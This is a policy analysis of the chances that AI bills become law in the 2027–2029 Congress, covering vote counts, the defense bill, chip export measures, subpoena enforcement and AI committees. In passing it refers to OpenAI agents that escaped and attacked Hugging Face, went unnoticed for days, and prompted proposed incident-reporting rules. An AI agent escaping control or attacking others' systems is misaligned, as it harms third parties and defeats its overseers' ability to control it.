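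Most of the pending bills focus on the cost of power lines. In 2024, utilities in seven PJM states charged customers $4.3 billion for transmission projects that connected data centers, according to an analysis that Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite. But the capacity charges are larger, and rules about power lines don't reduce them.

The case is weaker where a utility owns its plants, has spare grid capacity and charges data centers at least what they cost to serve. A federal rule that drove a data center away from such a utility could raise household bills. Congress could avoid this by applying stricter rules only where there is a measurable shortage, for example when an auction fails to meet the reliability requirement.

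### What regulators would need to know

Watten and colleagues couldn't observe how much power data centers used, so they assumed that the facilities ran at half their capacity when comparing them with other demand. Hourly meter readings would replace that assumption and show how much power data centers use when the grid is under the most strain.

Regulators would also need to see data centers' power contracts. Many are confidential, so consumer advocates often can't check whether the price covers the cost of service. For each major upgrade, a utility could report what it would have built anyway and what it built for the data center. Regulators could also require developers to disclose when they have asked several utilities to serve the same project, which would make demand forecasts more reliable.

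The most useful new study would cover bills since June 2025. Researchers could compare households in PJM's deregulated states with similar households whose utilities own their power plants, before and after the capacity price jumped. The researchers would have to account for storms, fuel prices and grid repairs.

Better estimates would also make it possible to check whether companies keep their promises. Anthropic has said it will cover consumer price increases tied to its data centers, according to EconoTimes. Working out what it owes requires an estimate of what households would have paid without those data centers.

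## Could any of these bills become law under President Trump?

Trump will be president throughout the 120th Congress, which ends in January 2029, 17 days before his term does. House Democrats can pass any of these bills through the House without Republican help. For a bill to become law, they also need Trump's consent or enough Republican votes to override his veto. He can consent by signing the bill or by leaving it unsigned for 10 days, not counting Sundays, while Congress is in session.

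### The votes each route needs

The table assumes that every member votes and that every Democrat supports the bill.

| Route | House votes | House Republicans needed | Senate votes | Senate Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump accepts the bill | 218 | 0 | 60, to end a filibuster | 4 |
| Congress overrides his veto | 290 | 30 | 67 | 11 |

Democrats would need votes from 9 percent of Senate Republicans to end a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need a quarter of Senate Republicans and about 17 percent of House Republicans. The number of House Republicans needed could fall from 30 to 28 if Democrats win the last two seats, both in Louisiana, which depend on December runoffs, according to the Associated Press' *Democrats increase historic US House majority to at least 259 seats* (2026).

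For each Democrat who votes against an override, one more Republican must vote for it. If 20 House Democrats and three Democratic senators opposed a bill, an override would take 50 House Republicans and 14 Republican senators. Absences make an override easier, because it needs two-thirds of those voting. They don't make it easier to end a filibuster, which takes 60 votes no matter how many senators are present.

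Trump's veto is probably a bigger obstacle than the filibuster. If he wants a bill, four Republican senators will almost certainly vote for it. If he doesn't, he can veto it, and Democrats would need 67 votes in the Senate to override him even if they had abolished the filibuster, which takes only a simple majority. They might still send him a bill they expect him to veto, so that Republicans have to defend the veto in the 2028 elections.

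Republicans have rarely helped to override Trump's vetoes. Congress overrode him once in his first term, on the annual defense bill, in January 2021. In January 2026, the House failed to override his veto of a bill on a Colorado water project, although both chambers had passed it without a recorded vote. About 35 House Republicans (16 percent) voted to override. The same share of the new, smaller Republican group would be 28, about as many as Democrats would need. Democrats would also need a quarter of Senate Republicans, which would be harder to get.

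As with the water project, a bill that passes by a wide margin may still lack the votes to override a veto. Almost every House Republican backed the Ratepayer Protection Act in September, but many might not vote to override if Trump vetoed a similar bill.

### Attaching AI rules to a must-pass bill

Democrats could instead attach AI rules to a must-pass bill, one that Congress has to enact regularly. Trump would then have to accept the rules or veto the whole bill. Members of Congress who oppose the rules would face a similar choice, because voting against them could also mean voting against military pay, for example.

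Congress usually passes such measures as part of the annual defense bill, and in early December 2026 the outgoing Congress was close to using that bill to restrict AI chip exports. In July, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that the act's supporters wanted two more export measures in the bill and that the Chinese government denounced the plan.

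Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes what the three measures would do:

- **The AI OVERWATCH Act** would stop Nvidia and other chipmakers from selling chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of such chips in other countries, and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
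- **The Chip Security Act** would have the Commerce Department require companies to track the location or inventory of advanced chips shipped abroad.
- **The MATCH Act** would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, which come mainly from Dutch and Japanese companies.

A provision can make it into the final defense bill even if only one chamber's version contains it, because leaders of both chambers negotiate the final text. By custom, they also seek approval from the committee that normally handles the subject. Leaders had already agreed to include the chip measures, and on December 3 they got the last approval they needed, from Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico calling this a "significant endorsement". As of December 4,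 leaders had not released the final text, both chambers still had to pass it, and Trump still had to sign it.

The administration had not asked for these measures. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). A year earlier, Nvidia, with White House support, had successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure from the defense bill. Republican leaders failed that year to attach a ban on state AI laws to the same bill. The defense bill is therefore an unreliable route for AI measures, even those with powerful backers.

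The chip measures did better in 2026 partly because the politics had changed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3 that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, and a scandal like that makes it harder for senators to side with the company. The measures also have Republican champions and are clearly connected to national security.

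Democrats will have more control over the next defense bill, which will probably reach Trump in December 2027. They will chair the committees that write it and those that approve additions. But the bill will still need 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans can insist on removing anything they won't accept.

Reports to the government about escaped AI agents, tests of models' hacking skills and money for the Commerce Department's testing center would fit a defense bill better than other AI proposals because they relate to security. Rules on household electricity rates do not, and a new right to sue AI developers would draw objections from the judiciary committees. Senators have already tried to add an exemption from antitrust law, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Such an exemption could let AI companies agree to slow down without being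 accused of running a cartel.

Congress must also pass spending bills every year, and it can use them to fund the testing center or bar an agency from spending money on a policy. These restrictions usually expire with the funding, so they are a poor way to create permanent duties for companies. They are better suited to stopping the administration from doing something, such as withholding broadband money from states with strict AI laws.

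### Which Republicans might vote for an AI bill?

Some Republicans have already backed binding rules or asked for a vote on them. They include Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, the three Republicans who signed the September 16 letter to House leaders, according to Rep. Trahan's office. The letter asked for legislation on AI oversight, security and transparency but did not name a bill, which made it easier to sign.

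Another is Nathaniel Moran, who is starting the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with two Democrats. It will be the first congressional caucus to focus on the safety and security risks of advanced AI, according to Newsweek. A caucus is an informal group that cannot send bills to the floor, but this one could help members agree on a bill's text before their party leaders take sides.

Erin Houchin sponsored the FRONTIER Act and Celeste Maloy sponsored the SAFE AI Act, so six House Republicans have now backed action on frontier AI in one of these ways. Even if all six return in January and vote to override a veto, Democrats would need 24 more Republicans. Others may agree with them privately, but the 173 who remain are probably less willing to defy Trump than the old group was. Democrats gained at least 45 House seats, and a wave like that mostly removes Republicans from competitive districts,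 who have the most reason to break with their party.

The Senate is more promising if Trump stays neutral. Republicans hold 44 seats, so at least four of them would have to support a bill for it to get the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Josh Hawley and John Kennedy have both proposed AI safety legislation, so a moderate bill might need only two more. In September, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

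Republican leaders are less interested. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) found broader willingness in September to regulate AI, but no agreement on whether Congress should do it. Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down" and rejected a moratorium, saying the United States would lose its edge over China. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' choice to succeed him, called for "decisive congressional action immediately".

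In June, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told reporters that he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee's chairman, rather than Obernolte, for AI legislation. He supported preempting state laws but didn't say which ones or for how long, according to Roll Call. Johnson and Scalise will lose control of the House schedule in January. After that, their opposition will matter less for passing a bill than for overriding a veto, when they can press Republicans to sustain the president's veto.

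### How divided are the Democrats?

Democrats disagree about how much to give up for Republican votes. On the day in June that Lori Trahan and Obernolte released their draft, a House Democratic commission on AI refused to support it. The commission's leaders, Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not be the basis for productive talks. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US labor unions, and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed the draft's three-year freeze on state laws.

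Lieu said the commission spoke only for itself and that he shared Trahan's sense of urgency. "In Congress, you have to build a consensus," he told Roll Call. He promised the commission would give Jeffries its own framework by the end of 2026, so House Democrats may start the new Congress with two competing plans.

The disagreement has narrowed since then. Lieu and Foushee signed Trahan's September letter, and in November Trahan dropped her bill's limit on state laws, which had caused much of the anger. That made the bill easier for Democrats to support but harder for Republicans, because the White House wants Congress to override state AI laws. Democrats could still offer a limited override in exchange for Trump's signature, but doing so would reopen the argument from June.

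The gap between Trahan and Bernie Sanders is wider. Sanders has proposed banning superintelligence, and in June he also proposed that the federal government take a 50 percent stake in major AI companies. A public fund would hold the shares, appoint board members and possibly pay dividends to Americans, as Alaska does with oil money. Members of Congress who want this may consider an incident-reporting law far too weak, but they have little reason to vote against one.

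Trump was also interested in public stakes in AI companies. He told reporters in June that he would discuss them with the companies, and spoke of an arrangement in which the public "essentially becomes a partner". He and Sanders probably disagree about who would control the companies. Still, Trump doesn't oppose every kind of government involvement in AI, and a deal could come on an issue where few people expect one.

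Democrats may disagree as much over how to use limited floor time as over policy. The Associated Press reports that they are preparing a 100-day agenda on the cost of living and a large set of investigations into the administration. A bill on electricity costs would fit that agenda well, but a complicated bill on frontier models would have to compete with health care and housing for floor time.

### Polls, campaign money and the midterms

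Large majorities want the government to do more about AI. In the Quinnipiac poll that found 91 percent support for guardrails, 74 percent of Americans said they don't trust the leaders of AI companies, and more than half thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64 percent of adults hold that view, including majorities of both parties. Republicans in Congress who vote for an AI bill are therefore unlikely to anger most of their voters.

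Voters can have opinions about AI without basing their votes on them. Sanders told CNN that AI became "a major campaign issue all over the country" in the midterms. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Both claims can be right, since candidates talk about many subjects that don't change the result. A Republican senator deciding whether to defy Trump has no clear example of a colleague who lost a seat over AI.

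Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving the House, thinks campaign money will prevent serious regulation. He said technology executives write the laws meant to govern them and fund politicians through political action committees, and that Congress will never "bite the hand that feeds it". The midterms are some evidence against this, because the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups that favor safety rules did well, according to Transformer.

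The groups' win-loss records don't show how much their spending mattered. In a year when Democrats gained so many seats, a group that backed mostly Democrats would look successful even if its money changed nothing. But members of Congress pay attention to these records, and they will fear the industry's money less if it failed to defeat the candidates it was spent against.

### What analysts expect

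Claims Journal reports that any legislation faces steep odds while Trump is president, but that a crisis could create enough support to overcome his opposition, and Democrats could use must-pass bills. Ed Mills, who manages policy research at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters after the election that "the probability of legislation is much higher than people anticipate".

Transformer also wrote that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. Technology governance expert Nuala O'Connor told Newsweek that AI companies should expect some congressional action on safety. She saw bipartisan support for safety requirements, possibly including independent testing and incident reporting. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected "an intense time for AI legislation" in the next few months, though he is also lobbying for such legislation.

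None of these forecasts includes a probability or refers to a particular bill, so they are hard to compare and will be hard to score later. Whether they come true also depends on what counts as legislation. A law that funds the testing center would prove Mills right in a sense, but it would disappoint anyone who wants licensed assessors.

Mills's point about a crisis is plausible, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Congress had not passed a law in response by the end of November. To lead to a law, the next incident would have to be much worse or happen when leaders who want to act control the schedule, as they will from January.

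### The proposals ranked by likelihood

The ranking below is a judgment based on the vote counts, the sponsors and Trump's record. It covers the period up to January 2029.

| Rank | Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Chance of becoming law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stronger rules on data centers' electricity costs | Several bills pending, all lapsing in January | Better than even |
| 2 | Incident reports from frontier developers | In the FRONTIER Act (introduced July 23; updated in a November 19 summary) and the SAFE AI Act (outline of November 19) | About even |
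| 3 | A required kill switch | AI Kill Switch Act introduced July 23; Senate blocked fast-tracking of Kennedy's bill in September | Less than even |
| 4 | Annual audits and licensed outside assessors | In the FRONTIER Act | Less than even |
| 5 | New liability for AI developers | AI LEAD Act introduced September 29, 2025; AI Agent Accountability Act introduced by October 1, 2026; CLAIM Act draft released October 7, 2026 | Unlikely |
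| 6 | A national halt to data-center construction | Introduced by November 12 | Very unlikely |
| 7 | A ban on superintelligence | Introduced September 23; no committee action by December 2 | Very unlikely |

Electricity costs come first because Trump has already accepted a rule on them in the December permitting law, which also gave him faster permits. Democrats could try a similar trade again. Almost every House Republican has voted for the idea that data centers should cover their costs, and Trump endorsed it in his pledge with technology companies. The main risk is that Democrats will ask for federal control of retail rates and lose the support of both Republicans and state regulators.

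Incident reporting costs companies little and doesn't delay their products, so a Republican who opposes slowing AI down can still vote for it. It would also fit in a defense bill. A kill-switch requirement also has Republican sponsors in both chambers and is easy for voters to understand. It ranks below incident reporting because Congress would have to decide when officials could order a company to use the switch, and Trump has resisted binding rules.

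Audits are probably more acceptable to Trump than his speeches suggest, because the accord he signed in September already calls for outside auditors. Licensed assessors and fines would go further than the accord. If Democrats also insist that states remain free to add their own rules, the White House would get little in return for signing.

New liability rules would face resistance from the White House and many Republicans. The narrow bill from Hawley and Chris Murphy has a better chance than Trahan's draft because it would not hold developers liable if they had taken reasonable care.

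A construction halt and a ban on superintelligence would each need a veto override, and neither has the support of all Democrats. Trump said on November 6 that he would work with states that "want to become RICH" by embracing AI, which suggests he would not sign a construction halt. A catastrophe could change which bills are most likely to pass, but it would probably help reporting rules, kill switches and emergency powers first, because bills on these are already written and have sponsors in both parties.

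## What hearings and subpoenas can do without a new law

Congressional investigations, unlike most of the Democrats' bills, do not need Trump's consent. From January, Democratic chairs can call hearings, put witnesses under oath and issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents, while the minority can only ask for these steps. In June 2026, Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat, had to ask the Republican chairman for another hearing on AI (Senate Banking Committee, *Letter to Chairman Tim Scott re AI hearing*). In January she will probably take over setting the committee's schedule.

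### From a letter to a court order

A committee usually begins with a letter asking for documents or testimony. A company can ignore the letter or send only part of what the committee wants. OpenAI took three weeks to answer Casar's August letter about the Hugging Face attack and left out the logs.

If the letter fails, the committee can issue a subpoena. The chair of the House Oversight Committee can issue one alone after consulting the senior minority member, according to K&L Gates' *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026). The law firm doubts that Democrats would give up this power. Senate committees generally need a vote or the senior minority member's agreement. Committees in both chambers must first organize and adopt rules, which often takes until late January or February.

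After a committee subpoenas a company, lawyers negotiate deadlines and redactions. The company can't refuse just because the documents contain trade secrets. It also has no Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination, although its executives do. A committee therefore has a stronger claim to OpenAI's logs than to testimony about them from its chief executive, Sam Altman.

If the company still refuses, the committee can vote to hold it in contempt and ask the full chamber to do the same. There are three ways to enforce the subpoena after that:

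- **Criminal prosecution.** The chamber refers the case to the US attorney in Washington. A convicted witness faces between one month and one year in jail. The statute makes it the prosecutor's duty to take the case to a grand jury, but the Justice Department has long claimed the right to decline. Under President Biden, it prosecuted Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon for defying the House committee on the January 6 attack, but not Trump's former chief of staff Mark Meadows.
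- **A civil lawsuit.** The chamber's own lawyers ask a federal judge to order the witness to comply. The Justice Department has no veto over this.
- **Arrest.** Either chamber can send its own officers to detain a witness, but neither has done so since the 1930s.

Two past cases show how long enforcement takes. Carl Ferrer ran Backpage, a classified-ads website that senators were investigating over sex trafficking.

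| Witness | Subpoena | Vote of the full chamber | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steve Bannon (criminal case) | September 23, 2021 | October 21, 2021 | Indictment on November 12, 2021; prison from July 1, 2024 |
| Carl Ferrer (civil case) | October 1, 2015 | March 17, 2016 | Court order to comply on August 5, 2016 |

In 2027, the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute those who defy a congressional subpoena, will still answer to Trump, so a civil lawsuit is the more credible threat against an AI company. If a committee issued a subpoena on February 1, 2027, and the case moved as fast as Ferrer's, a judge would not order the company to comply until December 7, and any appeal could take longer. That would probably be too late to influence the next annual defense bill.

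The House can enforce subpoenas more easily than the Senate. It can authorize a lawsuit by a simple majority, while senators can filibuster a similar resolution, so Senate Democrats would probably need four Republican votes. But House subpoenas lapse when a Congress ends, which gives a company some reason to stall until January 2029.

Most companies comply at least partly with subpoenas long before a contempt vote. OpenAI and Anthropic have another reason to comply, because both plan to sell shares and a fight with Congress would worry investors.

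Casar wants AI executives to testify under oath. The oath adds limited legal force, because knowingly lying to a congressional investigation about something important can be a crime even without one. In either case, the Justice Department would have to prosecute. Sworn testimony is still useful because it commits an executive to a detailed public account, which investigators can compare with documents and employees' accounts.

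### The likely chairs and what they want to investigate

On most committees, the senior Democrat will probably become chair. K&L Gates expected the parties to settle most of these posts informally before they become official in January. The table covers the committees most relevant to AI.

| Committee | Likely chair | Status in early December 2026 | Likely AI subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| House Oversight | Robert Garcia (California) | Senior Democrat; K&L Gates expects him to be chair | Companies' use of personal data |
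| House Science | Zoe Lofgren | Senior Democrat; running for chair | Security practices and incidents |
| House Energy and Commerce | Frank Pallone | Senior Democrat | Incidents and data centers |
| House Judiciary | Jamie Raskin | Senior Democrat | Intellectual property |
| Senate Banking | Elizabeth Warren | Senior Democrat | Chip exports |
| Senate Commerce | Maria Cantwell | Senior Democrat | Frontier models |
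| Senate Intelligence | Mark Warner (Virginia) | Senior Democrat | The administration's handling of frontier models |
| Senate Judiciary | Open | Dick Durbin, the senior Democrat, is leaving the Senate | Liability |

The Senate Judiciary post is the clearest vacancy. Lofgren announced her candidacy for House Science Committee chair the day after the election, in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee* (2026), but her colleagues still have to choose her. Future of Life Institute's *The Staffer’s Guide to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) lists Raskin as the senior Democrat on House Judiciary, which has already held hearings on AI and intellectual property.

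Warren has been the most forceful of these members about AI in general. On December 3 she said Congress needed to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence" and promised to fight for this in the new Congress, but she did not name a bill (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

House Oversight has the broadest powers, but AI may not be its priority. ABC News' *Democrats take the House. Here’s what they plan to investigate* (2026) reports that Robert Garcia, the committee's senior Democrat, gave this advice after the election: "Lawyer up". K&L Gates expects Garcia to focus on corruption and the cost of living, including "surveillance pricing", in which companies use personal data to set individual prices. Each standing House committee must file an oversight plan early in the new Congress, and those plans will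 be better evidence of how much attention AI will get than statements made just after the election.

The administration is another target. In August, Sen. Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators asked it to explain its unpredictable treatment of new models and its opaque standards for judging their risks, according to his office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). With a majority, Democrats could demand the unpublished framework for government access to models before release. But officials could claim executive privilege, and the law that lets the Senate sue to enforce a subpoena largely exempts officials acting in their official capacity. It might be easier to demand a copy from one of the companies that agreed to the framework.

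### Should AI have its own committee?

At least eight committees have some claim to jurisdiction over AI, so a company could receive eight overlapping requests while no committee had enough technical staff to understand the answers. In late November, Senate Democrats were still debating how to move quickly, according to the Associated Press article *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

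John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a select committee on AI, a special Senate panel for that one subject. In a November 19 letter to Schumer and Van Hollen, then rivals for majority leader, he said it should have the "power and resources" to help the Senate keep up with AI (Sen. Hickenlooper's office, 2026). It would complement existing committees and keep constant attention on AI. He also hoped it would make Democrats "the party Americans trust" on AI, so the proposal is partly about the 2028 election. He didn't say whether the committee could write bills.

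Other Democrats wanted a bipartisan Senate select committee on AI. Sen. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for one in September to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Sen. Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked both parties' leaders to support starting one at the beginning of the new Congress, according to his office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*. Before the election, House Democrats were preparing their own select committee with subpoena power, according to a Politico report cited in IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

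Van Hollen and Slotkin favor a joint committee with members from both chambers. Ted Cruz, the outgoing Commerce chairman, and Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, object to a new panel. Senior members tend to lose influence when a subject moves to another committee, so they have an interest in keeping the present system. But they also have a good practical argument, because select committees usually can't send bills to the floor. A bill on frontier models would still have to go through Commerce, and a new panel would spend months hiring staff.

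The House could create a select committee by majority vote when it adopts its rules in January. Senators could filibuster the creation of a Senate committee, and both chambers would have to agree to a joint one, so if Democrats create any new AI panel early in 2027, it will probably be in the House. Giving it a fixed end date and requiring it to send draft bills to the existing committees would reduce the risk of delay.

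### What the Nvidia hearing drew out

The Senate Banking Committee's hearing on December 3, while Republicans still ran it, is a recent example of what public questioning can achieve. The witness was Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang, who had returned to his job in November after a brief absence. The absence followed reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought Nvidia chips. US officials reportedly suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence, but Jensen Huang doesn't believe she is a Chinese asset.

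Huang acknowledged for the first time that Nvidia's advanced chips had been smuggled to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He also disclosed that Trump had called him twice during his absence from the company. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have administration officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return. Investigators might have learned all this privately, but without the hearing the public would not have heard it from Huang.

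Huang's most useful testimony for lawmakers was about Fleet Intelligence, a tool Nvidia developed to help locate its chips and detect smuggling. He said not every customer or country would accept it. That supports making location checks mandatory, as the Chip Security Act would, because smugglers are the customers most likely to refuse a voluntary check.

The hearing didn't settle whether Nvidia should have known about the smuggling or ignored warning signs. Mollman and Feldman report that Huang testified that, as far as he knew, Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was passing them on to China or planned to. He said the diversion happened after computer makers had built the chips into their systems, and that Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, told him, "I don't believe a single word that you say,"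 and called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board.

A Justice Department official told Newsweek that day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. But according to *Nvidia CEO faces fresh questions over chip diversion ahead of Senate testimony* (Sinkewicz, 2026), the department had also issued new subpoenas, so its investigation was evidently not over. During the hearing, Trump wrote that the investigation should be "strong, tough, and concise" and that Huang should be free to continue his work if it found nothing important (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony*, 2026).

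Public hearings are a poor way to establish complicated facts because many members have to share a few hours of questioning. The Senate hearing lasted three hours, while House members had questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours two days earlier. Long interviews and documents are better for finding facts, which a public hearing can then make matter politically.

Committee chairman Tim Scott demanded that Nvidia preserve its records. The committee also authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on December 17. The inquiry may focus more on the administration when Warren takes over, since she also asked why the government had let Huang put national security at risk.

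### Do hearings lead to laws?

Democrats and their allies told Reuters that controlling committees would help them build support for action if AI causes real harm, Claims Journal reports. The Senate's Backpage inquiry is a good precedent. In January 2017, investigators published a report based on documents Backpage had fought to withhold. In April 2018, Trump signed a law making it easier to prosecute and sue websites that knowingly help sex traffickers. The inquiry had leaders from both parties and focused on one kind of conduct.

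The Nvidia hearing is weaker evidence. Scott approved the chip measures in the defense bill the same day, but other congressional leaders had already agreed to include them.

Hearings can also take the place of legislation. Members get attention without taking difficult votes, and executives can make reassuring statements without committing to anything. In May 2023, Altman told a Senate panel that he favored a federal agency to license the most capable models. Two years later, at a hearing where Cruz called standards a "code word for regulation", Altman suggested the industry could work out the right standards itself, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

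Schumer has already tried a long inquiry into AI. In 2023, he and three other senators, two of them Republicans, held nine private forums with executives, researchers and advocates. That July, he predicted a legislative package within "months", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*. The effort ended in May 2024 with a report recommending new testing standards and at least $32 billion in spending over three years, as SecurityWeek's *Senators Urge $32 Billion in Emergency Spending on AI* describes.

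No such package became law. In December 2024, Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* reported that Cruz and a few other Republican senators had kept several AI measures out of must-pass bills. One measure, which had industry backing and broad bipartisan support, would have formally authorized the Commerce Department's testing center, then called the AI Safety Institute.

The forums took up much of a year, but they probably aren't why the bills failed. A few senators objected, and more expert briefings were unlikely to change their minds. The forums were voluntary and closed to the public, so they produced no sworn testimony or internal documents that might have pressured the holdouts. This makes them better evidence against voluntary briefings than against investigations with subpoenas.

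An inquiry into why OpenAI took days to notice its escaped agents would resemble the Backpage investigation if it were tied to a bill on incident reporting. A hearing where five chief executives discussed the future of AI would be more like the 2023 forums, even if they testified under oath.
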